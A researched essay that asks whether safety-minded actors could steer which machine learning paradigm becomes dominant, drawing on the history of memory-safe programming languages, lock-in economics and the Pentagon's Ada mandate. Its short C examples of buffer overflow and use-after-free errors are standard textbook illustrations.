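# Can safety-motivated actors steer which technical substrate becomes dominant? Memory-safe programming languages and machine learning paradigms

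## The question, and what a memory-safe language is

A substrate is a base technology on which people build many other systems, such as a programming language or a machine learning method. A weakness in a substrate carries over to whatever people build on it, and once enough software depends on the substrate, replacing it becomes slow and expensive. The standard example is C and C++, which programmers have used for most operating systems, browsers and network services. Both languages allow a program to read or write memory it shouldn't access, a mistake that attackers have exploited for decades. Engineers, companies and governments have spent much of that time trying to move programmers to languages that prevent it. Some people who worry about advanced AI would similarly like to move machine learning toward methods that are easier to make safe. Nobody has shown that they can, but the history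 of programming languages is some of the better evidence on whether they could.

A 2018 discussion on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety, compared the two cases. It took place under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, a post that reproduced an email from the researcher Andrew Critch. One commenter complained that most safety work either built prototypes with current techniques, which later techniques would make obsolete, or looked for flaws in particular kinds of system. The commenter used the C programming language to illustrate the problem with the second kind of work. C stores text as a series of bytes with a zero at the end, and a large industry grew up around exploiting and guarding against the resulting flaws. That industry would have been unnecessary if C had not been popular. The commenter thought that promoting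 some other language was probably "the highest-leverage thing to do" for an altruist in the 1980s who wanted future computers to be secure.

The proposal for AI was similar. Researchers would list the paradigms that might overtake deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and score each on properties such as interpretability, accurate estimates of uncertainty, and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. They would then pick the most promising paradigm, improve its benchmark results and promote it. The commenter believed that hype and path dependence, as well as merit, decide which paradigm wins, and so gave the AI safety community "a solid chance" of influencing the result. The general strategy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that improve safety is called differential technological development. *Notes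 on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Someone replied that the table of paradigms and properties would fill up with "no" and "maybe if we did more research", and that people were right to look for an approach that might work before rallying anyone to it. The commenter suspected that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, would be harder to fool than neural networks. Other participants cited a paper that had found tree-based models extremely easy to fool on a digit-recognition task, and one of them, reading its charts, judged the forest worse than the neural network. This was one narrow test, but it went against the hunch that a campaign for forests on grounds of robustness would have started from. Opponents of C had an easier task because the defect they wanted to remove can be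 described exactly.

### Two memory errors in C

To a C program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes. A pointer is a variable that holds one of those numbers, and C allows the program to follow a pointer wherever it leads. Suppose a program keeps each user's name in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, of eight bytes:

```c
struct account {
    char name[8];
    int  is_admin;
};

struct account a;
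a.is_admin = 0;
strcpy(a.name, input);     /* copy the name the user typed */
```

The function `strcpy` copies bytes until it reaches a zero, regardless of the destination's size. "Ada" fits in `name`, but "Alexandra" has nine letters and `name` holds only eight. The ninth letter overwrites `is_admin`, which sits directly after `name` in memory, and sets it to 97, the numeric code for "a". C treats any nonzero number as true, so unless the compiler has added its own checks, a later line that tests `is_admin` will give Alexandra administrator powers.

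An attacker does on purpose what Alexandra did by accident. The classic target is a return address, which records where the program should resume when the current function finishes. It is stored in the same region of memory as the function's buffers, so a long enough input can overwrite it and send the processor to an address the attacker chooses.

The second error is using a pointer after the program has freed the memory it points to. C programs request memory with `malloc` and release it with `free`, and the programmer has to remember which pointers are no longer valid.

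```c
struct session {
    void (*on_close)(void);    /* address of the function to run at logout */
    char user[24];
};

struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);   /* 32 bytes */
s->on_close = log_out;
free(s);                       /* s still holds the old address */

char *msg = malloc(32);        /* often the same 32 bytes */
read(connection, msg, 32);     /* data from the network */
s->on_close();                 /* jumps to whatever address arrived */
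```

Memory allocators tend to reuse a block of the right size that the program has just released, so `msg` often receives the block that `s` still points to. The attacker's message then overwrites the old session. Its first eight bytes replace the address of the logout function, so the last line jumps to an address the attacker chose. The attacker has taken control of the program without overrunning anything. The LessWrong commenter's diagnosis was therefore too narrow, since a version of C with better strings would still have had this problem.

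Both attacks are more complicated on a modern system than they look here. For instance, operating systems now load code at random addresses, so an attacker often needs a second flaw that leaks an address before they can use the first. Miller (2019), in *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, describes a shift over about twenty years from easily exploited stack buffer overruns to complex and expensive chains of several exploits.

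Real errors are also harder to spot than these. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes two in the company's Edge browser that testing and static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code, had missed. In the first, the programmer had correctly checked a position against the length of a string, but a later step could change the length before the copy took place. In the second, the browser took a pointer to a buffer belonging to a JavaScript object and then converted another value to an integer. The conversion could run more JavaScript, which could get rid of the buffer while the browser still held the pointer.

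A third case, in the software that connects virtual machines to a network, involved a data race, which occurs when two threads of a program use the same memory at once, at least one of them writes to it, and no lock makes them take turns. A virtual machine could send messages in parallel and cause its host to combine the address of a new buffer with the recorded ranges of an old one, which made the host write out of bounds.

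### Three ways to prevent them

A program is memory-safe if it cannot read or write memory it is not entitled to use. Microsoft divides memory safety into spatial safety (every access stays within bounds) and temporal safety (every pointer still points to valid memory when the program uses it). A memory-safe language provides both by default. There are three methods for doing this, and most memory-safe languages combine them.

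Run-time checks prevent the overflow caused by the name "Alexandra". The language stores the length of each array beside its contents and compares every index with that length before reading or writing. The index of the ninth letter fails the comparison, so the program stops or reports an error before writing anything to `is_admin`. An attacker can still crash the program this way but cannot take it over. Each access requires an extra comparison, although compilers can often prove a check unnecessary and leave it out.

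Garbage collection prevents the stale session problem by freeing memory automatically, so the programmer no longer calls `free`. A collector runs as part of the program, follows every pointer from the variables in use, and reclaims only the memory it cannot reach. As long as `s` points to the session, the session keeps its memory and `msg` is stored elsewhere. Collectors use memory and processor time, and many pause the program while they work. According to Microsoft, this overhead is why the languages used for operating-system kernels and networking code are usually not memory-safe.

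The remaining method is compile-time rules, which the compiler checks before the program runs. The compiler tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects any program in which a pointer could outlive the thing it points to. Rust's ownership rules are the best-known example. Such a compiler would reject the last line of the session example. These checks don't slow the running program, but the programmer has to write code that the compiler can verify. Compile-time rules also can't cover everything. An index that arrives over the network has no value until the program runs, so Rust checks array bounds at run time.

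The words "by default" matter in the definition. C++ offers a bounds-checked view of an array and "smart pointers" that keep track of ownership, but the programmer has to choose them, and Microsoft found it difficult to get people to do so. Memory-safe languages are safe unless the programmer opts out, as with unsafe Rust, the marked blocks in which the programmer may do things the compiler cannot check. According to SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named Rust, Go, Java, C#, Swift, Python and Ruby as memory-safe in joint guidance of June 2025. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* describes adoption of such languages as the "most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of flaw.

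### The 70% figure

Advocates of memory-safe languages nearly always cite the statistic that about 70% of serious security flaws in large C and C++ codebases are memory errors. This figure comes from two separate counts that measure slightly different things.

The first count comes from Microsoft, whose *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) credits it to a talk that Matt Miller gave at the BlueHat IL security conference that year. Microsoft's response centre has triaged every reported flaw in the company's products since 2004. Each year, roughly 70% of the flaws that Microsoft fixes and gives a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, are memory errors. The other count comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 bugs since 2015 that reached the browser's stable release and that the project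 rated high or critical in severity. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those, about 320 bugs, were uses of memory after the program had freed it, as in the session example.

Microsoft's figure is a share of all catalogued flaws, while Chromium's is a share of only the most serious ones. It is mildly reassuring that the two are so close despite this difference. But both cover only flaws that somebody found and fixed, and they don't measure how many attacks used memory errors, how much damage those attacks did, or how many errors remain. The share can also move well away from 70%. CPO Magazine reports that in Google's Android system it fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after Google turned to memory-safe languages for new code.

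The share of Microsoft's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors barely moved for over a decade. This supports the conclusion that well-funded companies with expert programmers kept producing memory errors, in about the same proportion to other flaws, for as long as they wrote C and C++. Microsoft goes further and concludes that tools and guidance were "demonstrably not preventing this class of vulnerabilities". That is a little too quick, because the share would also have stayed steady if code review, training and automated testing had cut every kind of flaw by the same proportion. Miller's account of rising costs for attackers also suggests that some defences helped considerably even where the errors remained.

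### Klabnik's objection

Not everyone who wants programmers to leave C and C++ thinks memory safety is the right criterion. Steve Klabnik, who had programmed in Rust for eleven years and helped to advocate for it, argued in *Memory Safety is a Red Herring* (2023) for drawing the line at undefined behaviour instead. A program has undefined behaviour when it does something for which the language's rules prescribe no result. The compiler may assume that this never happens and may rearrange or delete code on that assumption, so the damage can show up far from the mistake and even before it. Klabnik would distinguish languages in which behaviour is defined by default and the dangerous features sit behind a clear boundary from C and C++, in which undefined behaviour can arise anywhere.

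His examples show differences that the usual label misses, such as how languages handle a loop that removes items from a list while still going through it. In C++ the behavior is undefined. Some Java collections detect the problem and raise an exception, and Rust's compiler rejects the code. Ruby keeps running but gives an odd result. If a loop over the numbers 1 to 4 prints each number and then removes the first item in the list, it prints 1 and 3 and stops. This is a bug, but the programmer can see it and reason about it.

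Data races are a harder case. They are undefined behaviour in C++ and Rust, though Rust's compiler prevents them in safe code. Java's specification guarantees that a race cannot, for instance, change the length a program reads for an array. Klabnik first wrote that a race in Go would merely give you 998 where you expected 1,000, but after a reader corrected him, he added that it could be worse. A Go slice consists of a pointer and a length, and a race can leave the program with the pointer of one slice and the length of another. This is much the same fault as the one in Microsoft's virtual machine software, yet Go is on the agencies' list.

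He also answers newcomers who ask how Python can be memory-safe when so much Python code is a thin wrapper around C. If calling unsafe code made a program unsafe, no program would be safe, because every program calls the operating system. With a safe language, programmers know where to look when something goes wrong.

Klabnik does not think Rust's advocates were wrong to emphasize memory safety. It is easier to explain than undefined behavior, its failures have obvious consequences, and "undefined behavior is scary" would have been a poor slogan. But a customer who insisted on a memory-safe language would reject Carbon and cpp2, two proposed successors to C++, however many errors they removed, because as far as Klabnik knew, neither aimed to be memory-safe by default. Anyone who wants to steer a substrate has to choose a criterion early, and that criterion will exclude some partial improvements.

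### Steering a machine learning paradigm

A machine learning paradigm is a combination of four layers: a learning method, an architecture, a training objective and a form of reasoning. Today's large language models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network in small steps to reduce its error. Most use the transformer architecture, in which each piece of the input can draw on the others. The training objective is at first to predict the next piece of text, and later to earn reward from human raters or automatic checks. Many models reason by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer.

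Developers can change any one of these four layers and keep the rest. They could swap the transformer for another network design and still train it by gradient descent on the same text. They could also let a model do its intermediate steps in internal vectors that no person can read. Persuading them to keep the reasoning legible instead would steer one layer, and they would keep their chips, software and nearly all their know-how. Replacing all four layers would mean giving up most of that at once. Changes in programming have the same range, from a compiler option that adds bounds checks to existing C++ up to a rewrite in a new language.

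The 2018 proposal did not distinguish between these kinds of change. One alternative the commenter mentioned, gcForest, replaces neural networks with layers of decision trees, which changes both the learning method and the architecture. Another, Uber's Pyro, is a language for building probabilistic models, which can contain neural networks trained by gradient descent. A safety community might well be able to promote a change like Pyro even if it had no hope of promoting one like gcForest.

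Steering means causing a substrate to become dominant when it otherwise would not have, or sooner than it otherwise would have. Sooner counts because a ten-year delay means ten more years of code written in the old language, which somebody then has to maintain. A successful campaign is not enough to show steering, because the substrate might have become dominant anyway. Showing it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign. The evidence for that estimate is usually indirect, such as what similar organisations did without the same pressure, what happened after a rule lapsed, and whether adoption began before the campaign did.

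The answer can also vary by domain. A substrate is dominant in a domain if people use it by default for most new work there, even if older systems persist. Microsoft describes most programming languages in use as already memory-safe, because they have some form of garbage collection. An altruist who promoted such a language in the 1980s would have seen that kind of language become dominant in much of computing, but might have made no difference, since programmers had their own reasons to want a language that managed memory for them. Those reasons were weaker in kernels, browsers and network services, where programmers kept using C and C++.

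## How market forces spread C, and later Java

Programmers rarely choose a language on its merits alone. A language with many users has more libraries (reusable code) and more people who already know it, so each new user makes it a little more attractive to the next. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and it can keep a technology in use after people have found something better. This is partly why C lasted so long, though C also had advantages when programmers first adopted it.

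### Arthur's model of lock-in

The standard economic model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for newcomers, who arrive one after another in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each picks one technology and keeps it. A technology's value to a newcomer is its natural appeal plus a fixed benefit for each person who has already adopted it.

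Someone who naturally prefers B will still choose A if enough other people have. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical summary, gives a condition that amounts to this:

```
A's lead in adopters  >  preference for B / benefit from each earlier adopter
```

Suppose that a newcomer values B at 30 and A at 20, a preference of 10, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5. The threshold is 10 / 0.5, or a lead of 20. If 35 people have already adopted B, the newcomer's choice depends on A's adopters as follows:

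| Adopters of A | A's lead | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 37.5 | 47.5 | B |
| 50 | 15 | 45 | 47.5 | B |
| 55 | 20 | 47.5 | 47.5 | Either |
| 56 | 21 | 48 | 47.5 | A |

Once A leads by 21, everyone who arrives chooses it, including people who would otherwise have preferred B. Each arrival then extends A's lead, so the market is locked in. If the people who prefer A have an equally strong preference, B locks in when it leads by 21.

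Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one at random. Starting from zero, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and the race lasts 441 arrivals on average. If a sponsor subsidizes everyone who chooses B by 5 from the start, B's chance of winning rises to about 74%, the same as with a head start of ten adopters. But if the sponsor waits until A leads by 60, even the people who like B best gain 20 more from choosing A, and a subsidy of 5 changes nobody's choice. Arthur concluded in an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that small taxes and subsidies lose their effect once a market has locked in.

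Among other simplifications, the model assumes that nobody owns A or B, so nobody has a reason to promote either. It also assumes that the benefit of another adopter never levels off. Arthur notes that if it does, both technologies can survive. Programming languages are closer to that case, since dozens have kept a following. Lock-in is easier to see within a domain, such as operating-system kernels, than across programming as a whole.

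### How often the worse technology wins

Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, agree in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that early choices constrain later ones, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with a technology that people could have known was worse and could have avoided. If two products are equally good, it does no harm that chance picked the winner. If nobody could have known that the loser would turn out better, the choice is regrettable but wasn't a mistake at the time. They count a choice as a market error only if somebody knew or could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it.

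In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter of A gets a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B gets only 4, but B's payoff grows faster and eventually overtakes A's. Newcomers who look only at today's payoff all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who could foresee B's advantage could profit by acquiring the rights to B, paying people to adopt it early and recovering the cost from later adopters. They calculate that with 100 expected adopters, an owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments, and an owner of A only 1,450. A can still win if newcomers look only at today's payoff and nobody knows that B is better. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that a market error only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that B was better and failed to profit from it.

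Their main case is the contest between the Betamax and VHS videotape formats, which people often cite as a victory for the worse product. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS recorders arrived in the summer of 1977. Despite this lead, VHS was outselling Betamax within months because its larger cassette allowed longer recordings, an advantage that customers could see and valued more than a compact tape.

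A buyer could compare two hours of recording time with four, but could not tell how many memory errors a program contained. The people who chose the programming language also bore little of the loss when an attacker broke into a customer's computer. That would discourage safe languages even without increasing returns. The correction that Liebowitz and Margolis describe also requires someone to own the better technology and be able to charge for it, which is difficult with a programming language that anyone may implement.

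### C's rise with Unix

C began as a tool for a few researchers at Bell Labs who had very little computing power. Ken Thompson started the Unix operating system on a machine with 8K words of memory and wrote a small language for it called B. Dennis Ritchie turned B into C between 1971 and 1973. In *The Development of the C Language* (1993), Ritchie recalls that the group considered implementing a major language of the time, such as Fortran or Algol 68, but that this seemed hopelessly large for their resources. Type safety, the enforcement of rules about what kind of data a program may use where, seemed less important then than it did later.

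Some of C's weaknesses came from small decisions made for convenience. B's predecessor, BCPL, stored the length of each string in its first byte. In B, Thompson instead marked the end of the string with a special character, partly because a one-byte count limited a string's length and partly because keeping the count seemed less convenient. C inherited this design, which the LessWrong commenter complained about. Keeping the length would not have prevented overflows on its own, since a program also has to check how much room there is at the destination. The decision dates from around 1970, before C had a significant market.

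Existing code began to constrain the language almost at once. When Ritchie added a new logical operator in the early 1970s, he kept the awkward precedence of an old one so that people could convert their B programs more easily. He later thought that he should have changed it, and C programmers still need an extra pair of parentheses in a common kind of test. The constraint was greater by 1983, when a committee set out to standardize C. The committee had a better way of declaring functions, which let compilers check the types of arguments, but it thought outlawing the old way was infeasible, so the 1989 standard permitted both.

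Ritchie considers Unix the most important cause of C's success. Unix's developers rewrote its kernel in C in the summer of 1973 and later moved the system to other computers, including the popular VAX. Ritchie says Unix's real growth began once it had proved portable. In the 1980s, C compilers appeared for nearly every kind of machine, and C became popular for commercial software on personal computers. He also says C met a need for a language efficient enough to replace assembly language, in which the programmer writes the processor's instructions one by one.

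Richard Gabriel, an opponent of C, reached a similar conclusion. He ran a company that sold Lisp, a garbage-collected language, and by 1989 its business was going badly. *Is Worse Really Better?* summarizes two design philosophies he described in a keynote speech that year. Designers who follow "the right thing" care equally about simplicity, correctness, consistency and completeness. Those who follow "worse is better" put a simple implementation and good performance first, and work on the rest only enough to get the job done.

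Gabriel's essay *The Rise of Worse is Better* explains why the second approach spreads. C and Unix were easy to move to new machines, worked well on the half of computers that were smaller or slower than the median, and provided 50% to 80% of what people wanted. He called them "the ultimate computer viruses". He also thought that programmers who used them learned to give up some safety and convenience for performance.

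In Arthur's model, the order in which adopters happen to arrive can decide which technology wins. Chance plays a smaller role in Gabriel's account, because C ran on machines that most people could afford, while Lisp needed better ones. If he was right, an altruist who wanted to promote a safer language around 1980 most needed a good compiler for cheap computers.

### What Hoare's customers wanted

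Some safety checks were practical even on small machines. In 1963 a small British computer manufacturer, a division of Elliott Brothers, delivered a compiler for the language Algol 60 that checked every array index against the array's bounds while the program ran. Tony Hoare had designed it on a computer with so little memory that a program one word too long could not run. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks so that their finished programs would run faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often the checks caught errors in real use.

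Hoare told the story in October 1980, when he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. By then C was spreading quickly. In *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) said he saw with "fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned the lesson, and that in any respectable branch of engineering such carelessness would long have been against the law.

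The anecdote shows that some commercial users expected bounds checks and valued them above speed well before C existed. It is weaker evidence about buyers in general, because these were the customers of one small firm and had used the checks for years before anyone offered to remove them. Elliott's customers liked bounds checks, which the compiler inserted for them, but disliked a safeguard that required more typing. Algol 60 made programmers declare every variable before using it, which catches misspelled names. In October 1963 Hoare passed on a request from customers to relax this rule, but the other members of the committee responsible for Algol refused.

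Systems software also lacked these checks. Elliott planned to write nearly all of its next set of operating software in assembly language, which has no such checks. Unix had started in assembly language too, so kernel programmers who moved to C gave up no safety and gained much convenience. C did more harm when people adopted it for applications, where languages with bounds checks were a realistic choice.

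### What programmers say they look for

The best data on how programmers choose languages comes from *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013). They combined several surveys with records of more than 200,000 projects from SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, and checked some of their results against a database of 590,000 projects. In the most useful survey, 1,679 people, 92% of them professional programmers, rated how much each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project. Asking about an actual project makes it harder for people to describe an ideal they don't follow.

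Open-source libraries ranked first, with more than 60% of respondents calling them a medium or strong influence. The next four were the need to extend existing code, the group's existing use of the language, the respondent's own familiarity with it, and the team's familiarity. Performance ranked sixth, safety and correctness tenth, and simplicity last, at about 25%. Correctness mattered somewhat more in larger companies, but so did existing code.

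A model that used only a language's overall popularity and the developer's previous language predicted more than 75% of the language choices in SourceForge's project records. Developers rarely switched between languages with similar designs, such as Lisp and Scheme. Meyerovich and Rabkin conclude that a language's advocates should pick a domain and try to persuade the programmers in it, rather than users of similar languages.

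Two results are more encouraging for anyone who wants programmers to switch languages. About 21% of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it, and older programmers knew much the same languages as younger ones. Adoption does not have to wait for a generation of programmers to retire, because people can learn a new language in months, but the code and libraries written in the old language remain.

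The low rank of safety should be read cautiously, because the survey did not ask about memory safety in particular and relied on people's own accounts of what had influenced them. By 2012 many respondents were also choosing among languages that were all memory-safe. Someone deciding between Java and Python has no reason to mention a property that both have, however much they value it. In a separate survey of 415 students on an online course, most of whom had jobs as programmers, garbage collection ranked ninth of 22 language features and static types (type rules that the compiler enforces) only fifteenth. The course taught Ruby, which has no static types, so its students probably valued static types less than programmers in general did.

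*Socio-PLT*, an earlier paper by Meyerovich and Rabkin, offers a reason why safety might sell badly even to people who would benefit from it. Many language features have benefits that programmers cannot observe directly or immediately, and so may not find compelling. Preventing an attack is one such benefit.

### Java and the other garbage-collected languages

Garbage collection was decades old by the time it reached most programmers. John McCarthy described it in 1960 as part of Lisp. Over the next three decades people used it in Lisp, Smalltalk and other languages, often in universities and research laboratories, where the machines had memory to spare. Python, which also frees memory automatically, appeared in 1991. Sun Microsystems released an early version of Java in 1995, 35 years after McCarthy's description, along with a white paper, *The Java Language Environment* (Gosling and McGilton,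 1995).

Sun designed Java for consumer electronics, not to make the world's software secure. According to *Java and Internet Programming*, a 1995 magazine article, a small team led by James Gosling began writing software for these devices in C++ in 1990, but ran into trouble because the devices used many different processors and the software had to be robust. The language they designed instead also suited the early web, where people had begun to download programs from strangers with no guarantee that a program wouldn't steal a password or delete a file. A browser can confine a downloaded program only if the program can't write to arbitrary memory, so Java needed memory safety for this use.

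Sun advertised Java's safety. Gosling and McGilton's 1996 edition of the white paper lists "Robust and Secure" second among the design goals, after "Simple, Object Oriented, and Familiar" and ahead of portability and performance. Some customers noticed the safety too. *EuroMUG 96* (Ertl and Rohde, 1996), a talk by two employees of the Swiss chemical company Ciba, lists Java's advantages for their work. They liked its resemblance to C, which made it easy to learn, and its ability to run on many platforms. Under garbage collection, they wrote "No more memory leaks and dangling pointers!!!"

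A dangling pointer is one that a program keeps after freeing the memory it points to, as in the session example, so these buyers wanted a large part of memory safety. But a leak, in which a program never frees memory it has finished with, is usually a nuisance rather than a security problem. Buyers grouped the two together, which suggests they were thinking of the hours they spent debugging. They seem to have wanted reliability and shorter development times, and got protection from attackers as a side effect.

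The other popular languages fit this reading even better. Web programmers used JavaScript, which also appeared in 1995, because it was the language browsers ran. Python's users accepted much slower programs in return for shorter and clearer code. Microsoft announced C# in 2000 as the main language for its own new platform, after a legal dispute with Sun over Java. All three languages manage memory automatically, but programmers had plenty of other reasons to adopt them.

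C's history also supports the view that buyers were not willing to pay much for safety alone. In the 1980s, C offered portability and speed without memory safety, and enormous numbers of programmers adopted it.

Sun also understood increasing returns. A biographical page, *W. Brian Arthur*, quotes Eric Schmidt, then Sun's chief technology officer: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas". Sun made Java free to download, gave it a syntax familiar to C programmers and had it built into Netscape's browser. Liebowitz and Margolis expect a technology's owner to act in much this way, spending money on early adopters in the hope of a later return. Java's success was therefore partly the result of steering by a company with commercial motives. Without Sun's campaign, garbage collection would probably still have spread, since computers were gaining capacity and Python and other garbage-collected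 languages were already available, but it might have taken longer.

### Where programmers kept C and C++

Java succeeded in applications but was little used for operating systems, browsers or firmware, the software built into devices. Microsoft attributes this to the overhead of garbage collection, which is part of the reason. A driver that has to respond within microseconds cannot wait for a collector, and a cheap controller chip may have only a few kilobytes of memory. Systems programmers also need to control how data is laid out in memory, which Java deliberately hides. Ritchie designed C's record types so that a programmer could describe the exact bytes of a directory entry on disk.

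Browsers had fewer constraints of this kind. Sun wrote one in Java, called HotJava, but it never had many users. Browser makers competed on speed and already had large amounts of C and C++ code, which they kept adding to.

The growing number of Java programmers also didn't make Java more attractive for this work. In Arthur's terms, how much an earlier adopter helps later ones depends on what the earlier adopter does, and a library for banking software doesn't help someone writing a disk driver. The new languages even created more work for C and C++ programmers, who wrote the standard versions of Python's interpreter and Java's run-time system.

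Garbage collection is also hard to add to C, which Ritchie described as "hostile" to it. A C program can disguise a pointer as an ordinary number, and a collector may then miss the pointer.

By 2000 the US Department of Defense had tried to make systems software safer by requiring the language Ada, and had dropped the requirement. Several research groups then tried to make safety compatible with systems programming. Cyclone, developed at AT&T and Cornell University from about 2001, was a dialect of C with bounds checks and compile-time rules against dangling pointers. To use it, programmers had to revise their C code and add annotations. CCured, from the University of California, Berkeley, worked on existing C programs. It analysed how a program used each pointer, proved many of the uses safe and inserted run-time checks for the rest. In the first published tests, these checks made programs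 between 0% and 150% slower. CCured also replaced `free` with a garbage collector. Neither project lasted long after its researchers lost interest, although the designers of Rust later adopted some of Cyclone's ideas.

Microsoft went further and built whole operating systems. Its research division began Singularity in 2003 and wrote most of it in an extended version of C#. Because the compiler could verify that one program would never access another's memory, Singularity could run programs side by side without the usual hardware barriers. Microsoft released the source code for academic use in 2008 but never sold the system. A larger team then developed a successor, Midori, which was intended to become a product. Microsoft ended that project around 2015 without releasing it, though it added some of the team's work to C#.

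These four projects showed that safe systems programming was technically possible years before Rust 1.0 was released in 2015. They are weaker evidence that the market rejected it, because Cyclone and CCured had no sponsor with Sun's budget and customers could never buy Singularity or Midori. Still, all four required people to accept slower programs, rewritten code or the loss of familiar software, and offered mainly safety in return. Meyerovich and Rabkin's respondents ranked safety below the libraries and existing code they would have had to give up.

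## The Pentagon's Ada mandate

From 1983 to 1997, the US Department of Defense required the programming language Ada for a widening range of its software. It could write this requirement into contracts, so it did not have to persuade programmers to value safety above libraries and existing code. Recent official advice on memory safety, by contrast, is voluntary. When the mandate began, the department was a large enough customer to have some hope of making Ada a leading commercial language too.

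### One language to replace hundreds

The department mandated Ada more to save money than to keep out attackers. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, cites an estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects in defence systems in the 1970s, though nobody made a thorough count. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number at over 300 in 1974. With so many languages, building good tools for any one of them was uneconomic, and often only the company that had built a system could maintain it. Between 1968 and 1973 the cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51%, although hardware was getting much cheaper.

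Representatives of the armed services and allied countries drew up requirements for a programming language to be used in embedded systems, the computers inside weapons and vehicles. They found that no existing language met the requirements, so the department held a design competition. In 1977 it hired four contractors to design candidates, which reviewers knew only by colours. Two years later it chose Green, designed by Jean Ichbiah's team at the French company CII Honeywell Bull, and named it Ada. The language became a military standard in 1980 and an American national standard in 1983.

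In the same 1980 lecture in which he praised bounds checks, Hoare complained that Ada's designers had ignored his advice to keep the language simple. He asked programmers not to allow Ada, in its state at the time, to be used where reliability was critical.

### The memory errors Ada prevents

Ada has the bounds checks Hoare wanted, so it prevents the "Alexandra" overflow. It also sets each new pointer to null, a value that points to nothing, and checks for null whenever the program follows a pointer. The National Research Council rated Ada and Java about equally on these checks and well ahead of C and C++. A programmer can turn the checks off with an instruction called `Suppress`. The international working group for Ada, ISO/IEC JTC1/SC22/WG9, describes this instruction as the programmer's assertion that a check will always succeed.

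Ada gives less protection against the stale session pointer. Its standard permits garbage collection but doesn't require it, and compilers for embedded systems generally left it out. Programmers instead release memory with the procedure `Unchecked_Deallocation`, which also sets the pointer they give it to null. If `s` were the only pointer to the session, the program would stop safely at the last line of that example. But if a second variable held the same address, it would still hold that address after the memory was released, and the attack could still work. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Annotated Ada Reference Manual* lists this procedure among the causes of dangling references.

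In Microsoft's terms, Ada provides spatial safety by default but only part of temporal safety. This gap matters less in weapons than it would in a browser, because many embedded programs reserve all their memory at the start and never free it.

### How the rule worked

In 1983 Richard DeLauer, an under secretary of defense, required Ada for all new mission-critical software. Good compilers did not yet exist, and contractors kept winning contracts with other languages. In 1987 the Defense Department extended the rule to nearly all software whose maintenance it would direct, including code contractors wrote. The rule also covered any upgrade that redesigned or added more than a third of a system. It exempted off-the-shelf products and software that the supplier would maintain.

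According to GAO's *Programming Language* (1991), the Army and Air Force required Ada for both weapons and information systems, while the Navy required it only for weapons. Congressional committees thought too many systems still used other languages, which was delaying the savings. In *Public Law 101-511* (1990), Congress therefore required Ada for all Defense Department software after June 1, 1991, but only "where cost effective", and let a designated official grant exemptions. In June 1991, the Navy extended its rule to information systems. Congress made the requirement permanent in the appropriations act for 1993, according to an Air Force legal memo that Garlington posted online (*AFMC Position on Ada Law*, 1996).

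Projects needed a waiver to write their own code in a language other than Ada. Managers had to show that the alternative would cost less over the system's life, and they had to choose it from an approved list that included Fortran, Cobol and several military languages, but never C. Only an assistant secretary of defense or the most senior acquisition official in each service could approve a waiver.

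### Why projects ignored it

The National Research Council found that these officials had granted just 31 waivers between 1992 and the time of its study: 14 to the Navy, 14 to the Air Force and 3 to the Army. They approved most of the requests they received. Yet in 1994, C made up 22% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages, compared with 33% for Ada. Some of the C may have been older than the rule or exempt from it, but the study committee concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

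Hagerty (1992), in *ADA AND THE MANDATE*, recounts a conversation with a congressional aide who claimed to have drafted the law. The department had told the aide that there were very few waiver requests, which seemed to imply universal compliance. Hagerty thought that inference ludicrous and suggested that lower commands were using whatever language they liked without requesting waivers.

Many managers feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them. A request also meant extra work and delay, because the waiver review was separate from a project's other approvals. The rule applied to each system as a unit. A project might consist of new flight software, a simulator based on existing C code, and test equipment with parts in several languages. The policy encouraged its manager either to write all three in Ada or to request a waiver for all three.

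Other managers followed the rule too literally, and some rejected good tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools did not produce Ada code. The committee also doubted that the approving offices had the expertise to judge all the requests they would have received under full compliance. The offices could handle their workload only because so many projects bypassed the process.

### Why commercial software undercut it

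In the 1970s the department commissioned most of its software. By the 1990s, a new logistics system typically ran on a commercial operating system and database, whose makers usually provided an interface for C. An Ada interface often arrived months or years later and cost more. A contractor could write one, but then had to revise it whenever the product changed. Even a project that was allowed to buy the database and willing to write everything else in Ada therefore paid extra to comply.

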